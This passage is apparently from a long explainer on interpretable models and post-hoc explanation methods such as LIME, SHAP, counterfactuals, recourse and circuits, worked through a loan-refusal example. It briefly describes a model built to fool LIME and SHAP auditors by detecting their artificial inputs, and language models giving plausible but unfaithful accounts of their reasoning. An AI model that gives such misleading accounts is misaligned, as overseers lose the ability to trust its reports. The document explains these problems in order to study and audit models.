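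For each dataset, they calculated how much lower the best method's error was than that of each model, and averaged the results. On average, the best method on a dataset had 8.3 per cent less error than LightGBM, a leading version of boosted trees, 14.4 per cent less than the EBM and 30.6 per cent less than the linear model. Their ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five. These figures are for tuned models that average several versions; with a single tuned version, the EBM's gap was 15.0 per cent.

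Percentage averages can exaggerate the practical difference, as the results on individual datasets show. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model predicts | Linear | EBM | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Pre-trained network (TabICL) |
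|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, German borrowers | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
| Airline passengers' satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

On the airline data, LightGBM's error was nearly two-thirds lower than the EBM's, but both models ranked almost every pair of passengers correctly. The differences on the German data were smaller than the variation between test runs, about 0.02. On the credit card data, the EBM came within 0.004 of the pre-trained network, while the linear model was 0.04 behind. On a diabetes dataset, the EBM scored 0.840 and LightGBM scored 0.837.

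It did much worse at predicting the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Its typical error was 1.94 decibels, against 1.45 for LightGBM and 1.07 for TabPFNv2, another pre-trained network. One likely reason is that the noise depends on several physical quantities acting together, which a model limited to single features and pairs cannot capture.

Pre-trained networks have improved quickly since. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the successor to TabPFNv2 outperformed tuned boosted trees on more than 100 tasks from healthcare, finance and other industries. The developer was testing its own product on its own private data. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a later TabArena ranking on 38 datasets, all of which involve predicting a category rather than a quantity. The best method there had 11.0 per cent less error than TabPFNv2, 16.4 per cent less than the EBM and 38.7 per cent less than the linear model.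 The gaps for readable models are larger than in 2025, but the tasks also differ, so better competitors may not be the only reason.

These results support Rudin's third step for lending if the lender accepts an additive model, but they support it less well for a points card. The linear model's loss of 0.04 in AUC on the credit card data means that it would rank a defaulter and a reliable borrower wrongly in about four more pairs per hundred. A card can recover part of such a loss by giving different points to different ranges of a feature. Caruana and colleagues tried this in a pneumonia model, using ranges that doctors had chosen, and lost only about 0.01 in AUC compared with smooth curves.

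Small differences on these leaderboards deserve little weight. Erickson and colleagues excluded data in which time matters, but a lender uses data on past borrowers to predict what future ones will do, perhaps in a recession. The researchers also did not test short decision trees or rule lists.

Billa and colleagues tested short trees and other interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no opaque models, so their results don't show whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones, but they help with choosing between readable models. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and a method that searches for short formulas performed clearly better than the rest. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the EBM had a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods overlapped. Measures of a dataset's size and complexity did not reliably predict which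 method would do best on it, so a lender that wants a readable model has to try several before concluding that it needs an opaque one.

### Images, text and language models

All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something. A photograph has millions of pixels, and assigning points to a single pixel would make no sense. Free text has a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Language models contain billions of numbers, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can do the same tasks.

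Developers can make part of an image model readable. Rudin and colleagues built neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network measures how closely the head resembles a stored sparrow's head and the throat a stored throat, then adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. The comparisons determine the answer, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, so a person who sees that two throats match may not be able to tell whether the colour, the texture or the lighting made them match.

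Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts instead of stored examples. They work in two steps:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

A neural network first estimates a list of concepts from the image. A second model, which can be as simple as a points-based scorecard, then calculates the output from those concepts alone. In one of Koh and colleagues' tests, the images were knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the output was the severity of arthritis. If the network misses a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that entry and see how the estimated severity changes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists this work among methods that gain interpretability without losing accuracy.

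The first step remains opaque, however. Experts also have to label every concept in the training images, which is expensive, and the model may do worse if they leave out a concept that matters. The estimates can also carry information that their names don't suggest. If the network reports bone spurs as a number between 0 and 1, small differences in that number may reflect something else in the picture. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from a particular type of machine. A list of medical findings would make such a shortcut harder to use but would not rule it out.

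Developers can treat text in the same way. If Ana wrote in her application that her bank's computer failure caused the missed payment, a language model could tick the "missed payment not the applicant's fault" box on the points card, which would cancel the deduction. Nobody could fully follow how the language model interpreted the application, but Ana could see whether the box was ticked and object if it was not.

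## How can the output of an opaque model be explained afterwards?

If Ana's lender replaced its short rule with a model of 500 trees, nobody could read the model to see why it refused her. But the lender could still feed in altered versions of her application and see how the score changed. Many post-hoc methods do only this, so they work on any model. Others examine the inside of a neural network or the training data. These methods explain different things, and few of the explanations suit everyone.

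| Method | Question it answers | Who can best use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs mattered most for cases like this one? | A developer or professional checking one output |
| Shapley values | How much did each input add to the gap between this output and a typical one? | A lender writing reasons for refusal, or an auditor |
| Counterfactuals | What change would have reversed the decision? | The decision subject |
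| Anchors | Which facts were enough to settle the decision? | Staff who want to predict similar cases |
| Influential examples | Which past cases led the model to this output? | A developer looking for bad data |
| Heat maps | Which parts of the picture mattered? | A doctor reading a scan |
| Concept tests | Does the model rely on a particular human concept? | An expert reviewing the whole model |
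| Features and circuits | What does the network compute on the way to its output? | Researchers with access to the network |
| Written self-explanations | What reasons does a language model give when asked? | Anyone can read them, but not check them |

The lender's real rule helps show how these methods work, because their results are easy to check against it. Suppose the rule is hidden in a computer that returns only scores, and that 45 really is Ana's debt ratio, not a typing error.

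### LIME

It may be impossible to describe simply how a complicated model treats every applicant, but a simple formula may imitate it well for applicants very similar to Ana. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It makes many altered versions of a case, gets the opaque model's output for each, gives more weight to versions closer to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the imitation g with the lowest value of

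L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues allow a fixed number of terms and rule out anything longer. L measures how badly g imitates f:

L = sum over all versions z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each part of the original that version z keeps. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

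We can alter Ana's application by replacing some of her values with those of a reference applicant who has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments, and who scores 650. Three inputs give only eight versions, so the computer can try them all. Suppose each swap halves the weight.

| Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45 | 1 | 560 | 1 |
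| 40 | 45 | 1 | 570 | 1/2 |
| 35 | 30 | 1 | 620 | 1/2 |
| 35 | 45 | 0 | 610 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 30 | 1 | 630 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 45 | 0 | 620 | 1/4 |
| 35 | 30 | 0 | 640 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 650 | 1/8 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 663.3 and subtracts 10 points for Ana's income, 50 for her debt ratio and 40 for her missed payment. In the opaque model, her debt ratio lowers the score by 60 points with a missed payment and by 30 without one. LIME's figure of 50 is an average that gives the 60 twice as much weight, because the versions with a missed payment are closer to Ana. The linear model gives her a score of 563.3 instead of 560 because a simple sum cannot reproduce the joint penalty. If the lender allowed only two terms, the linear model would omit income.

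The altered versions leave out words if the input is text and grey out patches if it is a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that classified online posts as Christian or atheist, with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. They found that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were atheist. A developer who saw this would know that the model was likely to fail elsewhere.

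"Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, also gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu, but an applicant such as Ana has less knowledge to check an explanation against.

Some lenders tried a cruder version of the idea, using one linear model to imitate the opaque model for all applicants. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US research centre FinRegLab wrote with a group of banks, warns lenders not to use such imitations for refusal notices because they inaccurately measure how much each input matters.

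### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings when the members contribute more together than separately. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his solution to the inputs of a model and called the method SHAP. Start with the reference applicant and change the inputs to Ana's values one at a time, noting how much each change moves the score. The size of a change can depend on which inputs have already changed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For input i out of M inputs, the Shapley value is

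φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that already have Ana's values, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the resulting score. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. When i is Ana's debt ratio, S can be any of four sets.

| Inputs already changed | Share of orders | Score before | Score after | Difference |
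|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 650 | 620 | −30 |
| Income | 1/6 | 640 | 610 | −30 |
| Missed payment | 1/6 | 630 | 570 | −60 |
| Income and missed payment | 1/3 | 620 | 560 | −60 |

The weighted average is −45. By the same method, the missed payment gets −35, because it lowers the score by 20 points in half of the orders and by 50 in the other half. Income gets −10 in every order. The three values add up to −90, the change from 650 to 560. The method splits the joint penalty of 30 points equally between the two inputs that cause it.

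Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives each input a single number and satisfies three conditions. The values must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. With LIME's usual weights, Ana's values miss the output by 3.3 points, which breaks the first condition. Other weights would fix this. If the regression must match Ana and the reference applicant exactly, and weights the other six versions equally, it produces −10, −45 and −35. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's programs, works this way.

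The number of sets doubles with every input, so a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts specific to one type of model. It also usually compares the applicant with an average over many people instead of one reference applicant, and the choice of people affects the values.

SHAP has become a standard tool in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 64 per cent of firms using AI said they used Shapley values, for all kinds of task. FinRegLab reports that US lenders with complex models increasingly use Shapley values to produce the reasons they must give applicants they refuse. Many compare the refused applicant with people they approved.

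A list of Shapley values needs further work before it can serve as a refusal notice. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four largest values all concern late card payments, on bank cards and shop cards, over 30 days and 90 days. If the lender printed the top four, the applicant would read the same reason four times. Shapley values can be added together, so the lender can combine these four into one reason.

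| Reason on the notice | Inputs combined | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent late payments on credit cards | 4 | 0.7 |
| Too much of the available credit in use | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcy | 1 | 0.1 |

The lender also has to state correctly whether a value was too high or too low. A model may treat both very low and very high credit use as risky, so "credit use too high" would be false for some applicants. *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the online lender Upstart's account of its own system, describes a score used to check whether such a statement fits the applicant's data. If the applicant left a question blank, the notice gives the missing information as the reason.

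Shapley values suit this task because US law requires the main reasons for a refusal but not the way to reverse it. They are less suited to showing how to reverse a refusal, because they leave out the cut-off and can understate the effect of a change. They assign 45 points to Ana's debt ratio, but she would gain 60 by lowering the ratio to 30.

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues used the method in a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to drop during surgery. The system displays the factors that raise or lower the risk, such as the patient's weight or the ventilator settings. An anaesthetist can use this list without a cut-off because she knows which factors she can adjust.

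### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without forcing companies to publish their models. To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, but gets the desired output y′. It minimises

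λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target and the second penalises changing the application. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is how far a typical applicant is from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if applicants vary widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that leave most inputs unchanged, and these are easier to explain.

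Ana needs 620 points and can get them in several ways. Suppose the MAD is 6 for income, 15 for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments.

| Change | New score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 65 | 620 | Approved | 5 |
| Debt ratio of 30 | 620 | Approved | 1 |
| Debt ratio of 40 and no missed payment | 620 | Approved | 1.33 |
| No missed payment | 610 | Refused | – |

The debt ratio of 30 is the nearest counterfactual. If debt ratios varied half as much among the lender's applicants, its distance would be 2, and the combined change would become the nearest at 1.67, even though nothing about Ana or the rule had changed. It therefore makes sense to give her more than one counterfactual, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. They start the search from several random points, which often leads to different solutions. DiCE, a program from 2020, searches for a set of solutions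 at once and scores more varied sets higher.

A search for counterfactuals can also return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues tested theirs on a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as −0.3. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which would show an auditor that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network did not use race, because it describes only one way to change the output.

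People can read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant who has $4,000 in her account and needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that $15,000 would also be enough and that the model won't treat her differently because she is two years older, but neither follows from the counterfactual. They propose that lenders attach to each explanation a card stating how long its advice holds. Their sample card, based on old German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks and states that this advice holds only if he doesn't open a current account.

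### Recourse

Recourse is what a person can do to get a different decision in future. A counterfactual describes how Ana's circumstances would have to differ for the decision to change, but not whether or how she could change them. She cannot undo a missed payment, though it may eventually disappear from her record. FinRegLab makes the same point about bankruptcies, which stay on US credit reports for years. If a bankruptcy was a reason for the decision, the lender must still say so, even though the applicant can do nothing about it.

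The obvious remedy is to search only for changes that a person can make. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) set out such a search and showed that some people have no recourse, meaning that no change they can make would reverse the decision. Suppose a lender's scorecard has three items that an applicant can change, each worth one point, and a pass mark of 3. If a characteristic that she cannot change costs her 1.5 points, she can score at most 1.5 and cannot pass. A lender can check for such cases before it uses a model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) surveys methods for training models so that people have recourse, or so that different groups need similar effort to obtain it. It finds that methods designed for credit scoring remain underdeveloped.

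Even a search limited to possible changes can produce bad advice, because changing one thing often changes another. Ana earns 35,000 and spends 45 per cent of it on her debts, so she repays 15,750 a year. The counterfactual with an income of 65,000 keeps the ratio at 45 per cent, which would mean that her repayments had nearly doubled. If she gets a raise and her debts stay the same, the ratio falls. At an income of about 42,300, it would be 37 per cent, the joint penalty would no longer apply, and she would score just over 620, so she needs a raise of about 7,300 rather than 30,000.

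*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that the changes suggested by counterfactual explanations can be larger than necessary, because these explanations ignore how one change affects another. In its example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. For an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, the counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The paper's method is therefore to find the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a causal model to work out everything that each action would change.

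Causal effects can also make recourse harder. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need an extra 0.5 of income if spending stayed the same. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by a share α of any extra income, the applicant needs an extra 0.5/(1 − α), which is a full unit when α is a half. If all the extra income is spent, no raise is enough.

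A lender can calculate counterfactuals from its model alone, but to give sound advice on recourse it also needs to know how changing one of an applicant's circumstances would affect the others. Past applications show that income and savings are correlated, but not how much Ana's savings would grow if her income rose. Karimi and colleagues' calculation requires a complete causal model, which Plečko and colleagues consider too demanding a requirement for most practical uses.

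Plečko and colleagues add that a person's circumstances may differ the second time. A student who fails an exam and then attends office hours has the same ability at the resit, but perhaps less sleep. They treat recourse as a matter of probability and look for the cheapest action that makes success likely enough:

minimise cost(action), subject to P(approval after the action, given the person's data) ≥ t

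A higher t gives safer but more demanding advice. The probability is easier to estimate from records of the same people before and after they acted, and a lender could collect these from applicants who apply again. Until then, it could tell Ana that a ratio of 30 would have been enough under the present rule, but it shouldn't promise that 30 will be enough next year.

### Anchors and sufficient reasons

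An anchor is a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output as in the original case, whatever the other inputs are. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. If A is the set of conditions, x the original case and z an altered version, an anchor must satisfy

P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A ) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. The program builds up candidate rules, tests them on random versions of the case, and concentrates its tests on the most promising ones. It prefers rules that apply to many cases.

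For Ana, one candidate is "refuse if the debt ratio is at least 45 and there is at least one missed payment". Under the lender's rule, this candidate can fail only for people who earn 65 or more. If at most 3 per cent of the tested versions with such debts and missed payments have incomes that high, it holds for at least 97 per cent of them. A loan officer could use it, but not a list of Shapley values, to predict the outcome for the next applicant with similar debts.

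Even a small chance of failure may be too much in a serious decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes logical methods that look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Ana's income of 35 and debt ratio of 45 form such a set, because even with no missed payments she would score only 610 and be refused. Her missed payment is not in the set, although its Shapley value is −35. Both results are correct, because the missed payment lowered her score but did not change the decision.

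### Influential training examples

The methods so far explain an output by its inputs. A developer may also want to know which past cases led the model to treat those inputs as it does. The direct way to find out is to remove a past borrower from the training data, retrain the model and see how Ana's score changes, but doing this for every past borrower would take far too long. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a statistical tool, to estimate the change without retraining. The estimate combines the direction in which the past case pushed the model's internal numbers with the effect of a small shift in that direction on the new output. In 2023 Roger Grosse and other researchers, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, applied a version to language models with up to 52 billion such numbers.

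Suppose a clerk mistakenly recorded a batch of loans as defaults, and most of those borrowers had high debts and a missed payment. The lender's joint penalty might come from that error. Neither SHAP nor a counterfactual would reveal it, because both describe the trained model rather than the data that shaped it. A list of the most influential past cases might lead a developer to the batch. Ana could do little with the list, and the lender could hardly send her other people's financial records.

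### Heat maps and human concepts

For pictures, the most common explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that mattered most to the output. Burkart and Huber name two ways to make one. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015, divides the output among the numbers that contributed to it, working backwards layer by layer to the pixels. Grad-CAM, from 2016, uses a late layer of the network, where the numbers represent larger patterns, so its maps are coarser but often easier to read.

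Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, compares the input image with a reference such as a black image. It moves from one to the other in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect on the model's output along the way. The method is closely related to Shapley values, and according to FinRegLab, lenders that use neural networks tend to choose it to explain why they refused an application.

Radiologists already work with heat maps. For example, the South Korean company Lunit sells software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays and mammograms in colour. This suits a radiologist, who can look at the marked area and form her own opinion. But a heat map shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights a spot on the lung, she still doesn't know whether its shape, brightness or edge led to the model's result.

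Been Kim and colleagues developed a method in 2018 that directly tests whether a network uses a particular concept, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. A researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and records the numbers that both produce in one of the network's layers. A simple linear model learns to tell the two groups apart, and this gives a direction in that layer for "more striped". The researcher then shifts the numbers for each zebra picture slightly in that direction and counts how often the network becomes more confident that the picture shows a zebra. The result describes how the network treats zebra pictures in general, but doesn't explain why it labelled a particular one as it did.

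Kim and colleagues tried this method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They found that a sign doctors associate with moderate disease also influenced the mild grade, and that the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A specialist can understand that finding and tell the developers what to correct. The method works only for concepts that someone thinks of testing, whereas the concept-based models in the previous section have to calculate their output from a fixed list of concepts.

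### Features and circuits

Some researchers try to work out what a network computes without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2020 that image networks contain features, such as detectors for curves, and circuits, the connections that combine simple features into complex ones. They traced how a network combined detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies to detect cars.

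A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list. It minimises

(error in reconstructing the original numbers) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

so that only a few features are active at a time. A person, or another language model, then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a name. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models this way.

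In 2025 the company's researchers also traced how such features affect each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than naming a feature, because the researchers changed the calculation and predicted the result. However, they estimated that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. It also requires full access to the network and hours of expert work on a single answer, so it is far more suitable for researchers studying a model than for a bank that has to explain thousands of refusals.

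### Explanations that language models write

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary words on request, in two different ways. In one, a separate method such as SHAP does the analysis and the language model only writes it up. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted. The language model turns a chart with the entry "prior admissions = +0.78" into a sentence telling the patient that past hospital visits were the strongest factor. The patient can then ask what that means. Upstart described a similar arrangement for its refusal notices, in which a language model drafts the standard messages and a person revises them. Someone can check the language model's sentences for errors by comparing them with the numbers from the analysis.

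In the other, the language model explains its own answer. Suppose a loan officer gives a language model Ana's file, receives the advice to refuse, and asks why. The model generates its reply as it does any other text, one piece at a time, based on the conversation so far. Nothing in that process requires the reply to describe the calculation that led to the advice. The reply may mention her debt ratio because the ratio affected the advice, or because people usually give that reason for refusing a loan.

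Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, that text can influence the answer, but the model may also use information that it never writes down.

Mathur and Desai describe David, who asks a travel assistant why it suggested a destination. It replies that it prioritized family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the suggestion or whether the assistant built a plausible story from them afterwards. The loan officer would be in the same position. She could learn more by changing the debt ratio in Ana's file and asking for the advice again.

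## Do post-hoc explanations describe the model truthfully?

Ana's Shapley values depend on which applicant the lender compares her with. Her debt ratio was the main reason for her refusal when the reference applicant was Ben, who has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments. If the lender instead compares her with Carla, who has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 45, no missed payments and a score of 600, Ana's missed payment becomes the main reason. Her debt ratio then accounts for none of the difference in their scores, because it is the same as Carla's.

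| Ana's Shapley values | Compared with Ben (650) | Compared with Carla (600) | Compared with Dev (630) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | −45 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment | −35 | −50 | −50 |
| Total | −90 | −40 | −70 |

Comparing Ana with Dev, who has an income of 45, a debt ratio of 45 and no missed payments, also makes the missed payment the main reason. Dev would get the loan, so this result doesn't depend on comparing Ana with Carla, whom the lender would refuse too. Ana and the rule are the same in every column.

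The lender could also skip Shapley's averaging and reset one of Ana's inputs at a time to Ben's value. Her score would rise by 10 points for income, 60 for the debt ratio and 50 for the missed payment. These add up to 120, but her score is only 90 points below Ben's. The joint penalty of 30 points disappears when either the debt ratio or the missed payment is reset, so this method counts it twice.

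All of these figures are correct, but "your debt ratio lowered your score by 45 points" is incomplete without "compared with Ben", which a refusal letter would probably leave out.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did and plausible if it convinces the reader, and it can be one without the other. An explanation produced with LIME showed that a model recognised atheists' posts by the word "Posting", which was faithful but made no sense as a reason for the classification. If a lender's model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, a letter attributing the decision to heavy debts would be plausible but unfaithful. Someone who judges explanations by plausibility will tend to accept that letter and dismiss an explanation that exposes a fault in the model.

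Researchers have often made a similar mistake when comparing explanation methods, by rating a method on whether experts find its results plausible or whether other methods agree with it. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls this circular. But it is hard to do better, because when nobody can follow how a model works, there is no known true explanation to check against. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests.

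### Scrambling the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps meant to explain a trained image network. They replaced the network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a faithful map should have changed a great deal. Plain sensitivity maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular way of making sensitivity maps sharper, kept producing almost the same picture until the scrambling reached the lowest layers.

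The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. Its pictures looked much like some of the heat maps. A doctor who sees the outline of a tumour highlighted may conclude that the network examined the tumour, when the method has only traced the edges in the scan.

Although failing this test is a bad sign, passing it proves little, because maps containing no useful information can pass easily, as Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023. They also pointed out that strong signals from the untouched lower layers tend to stay strong after the upper layers are scrambled, so even a good map should change only partly.

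A developer can also design a model to mislead explanation methods. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that could detect such cases. It based its predictions on race for real defendants and on a harmless feature for the artificial ones, so the explanations often attributed its predictions to the harmless feature. A lender could hide discrimination in the same way.

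### Tests with known answers

Katakam created three prediction tasks with known formulas for the outcomes. Each has 5,000 cases and 20 inputs, of which only five or six affect the outcome. In the linear task the outcome depends on weighted sums, in the nonlinear task it also depends on curves and products, and in the third task it depends mainly on pairs of inputs multiplied together. Katakam trained a neural network on each task, ran five explanation methods, and measured the share of credit each method gave to inputs that don't affect the outcome. The table gives the averages over four repetitions for four of the methods.

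| Share of credit given to irrelevant inputs | Linear | Nonlinear | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

Spreading the credit evenly over all 20 inputs would give 70 per cent of it to irrelevant ones in the last column, and LIME did only slightly better. It did well on the linear task, as one would expect, since it approximates the model with a linear formula.

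AGOP-IxG is Katakam's method, which uses the network's behaviour on all its training cases to filter noise out of each explanation. Katakam also designed the benchmark, so the method's lead is unsurprising. More seriously, the known answers describe the formula behind the data, whereas a faithful explanation should describe the network. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training cases but only about 84 per cent on new cases in the third task, so they had memorised random noise and may have used the irrelevant inputs. If so, some of the credit counted as an error in the table faithfully described the network.

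The methods were hard to tell apart on real data. Katakam took two standard datasets, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults, blanked out the inputs each method ranked highest, and retrained the network to see how far its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount for all five methods. This test has its own weakness, because the retrained network is a different model and may find substitutes for the missing inputs.

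### When methods disagree

A bank that runs two explanation methods on one model may get two different lists of reasons. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered this problem at work. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to the same models, using data that included records of German borrowers and the criminal records used to study COMPAS. They checked, for example, how many of the most important inputs two methods had in common and whether the methods agreed that an input counted for or against someone. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists had no principled way to choose between them, so many used the one they favoured.

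Some researchers conclude that the most popular method is simply wrong. Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP can give no credit to the only input that matters. One of their examples is a tiny model with two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1:

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and a = 1 guarantees that output whatever b is. SHAP uses average outputs, treating all four input combinations as equally likely. The average is 0.75 if neither input is known, 1 if only a = 1 is known, and 1.25 if only b = 1 is known. Learning a first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it after b lowers the average by 0.25. These changes cancel, so the Shapley value of a is zero, while b, which makes no difference in this case, gets 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples in which the output changes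 smoothly with the inputs, so the problem is not limited to crude models.

Their replacement, nuSHAP, keeps Shapley's formula but values a set of inputs at 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the tiny model, this gives input a all the credit. The researchers compared how SHAP and nuSHAP rank inputs on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates their results. The average overlap was close to 0 for pictures of handwritten digits, but 0.37 for income data and 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers.

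The correction also produces odd results. Because Ana's income and debt ratio are enough to guarantee her refusal, nuSHAP would give half the credit to each and none to her missed payment. Yet her income lost her only 10 points compared with Ben, while the missed payment lost her at least 20.

### When models disagree

Explanations can also differ because the models do. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and kept only the cases where all five made the same prediction. SHAP then ranked the inputs for each model. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic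 regression. In about three-quarters of comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs, the ones most likely to appear in a refusal notice.

The boosted trees and the logistic regression both rated some defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk. For these defendants, SHAP gave the most weight to past convictions when explaining the trees and to age when explaining the regression. On an income dataset, sex was among the top three inputs for the logistic regression but not for the boosted trees. An auditor looking for discrimination would therefore suspect one model and not the other, although they made the same predictions.

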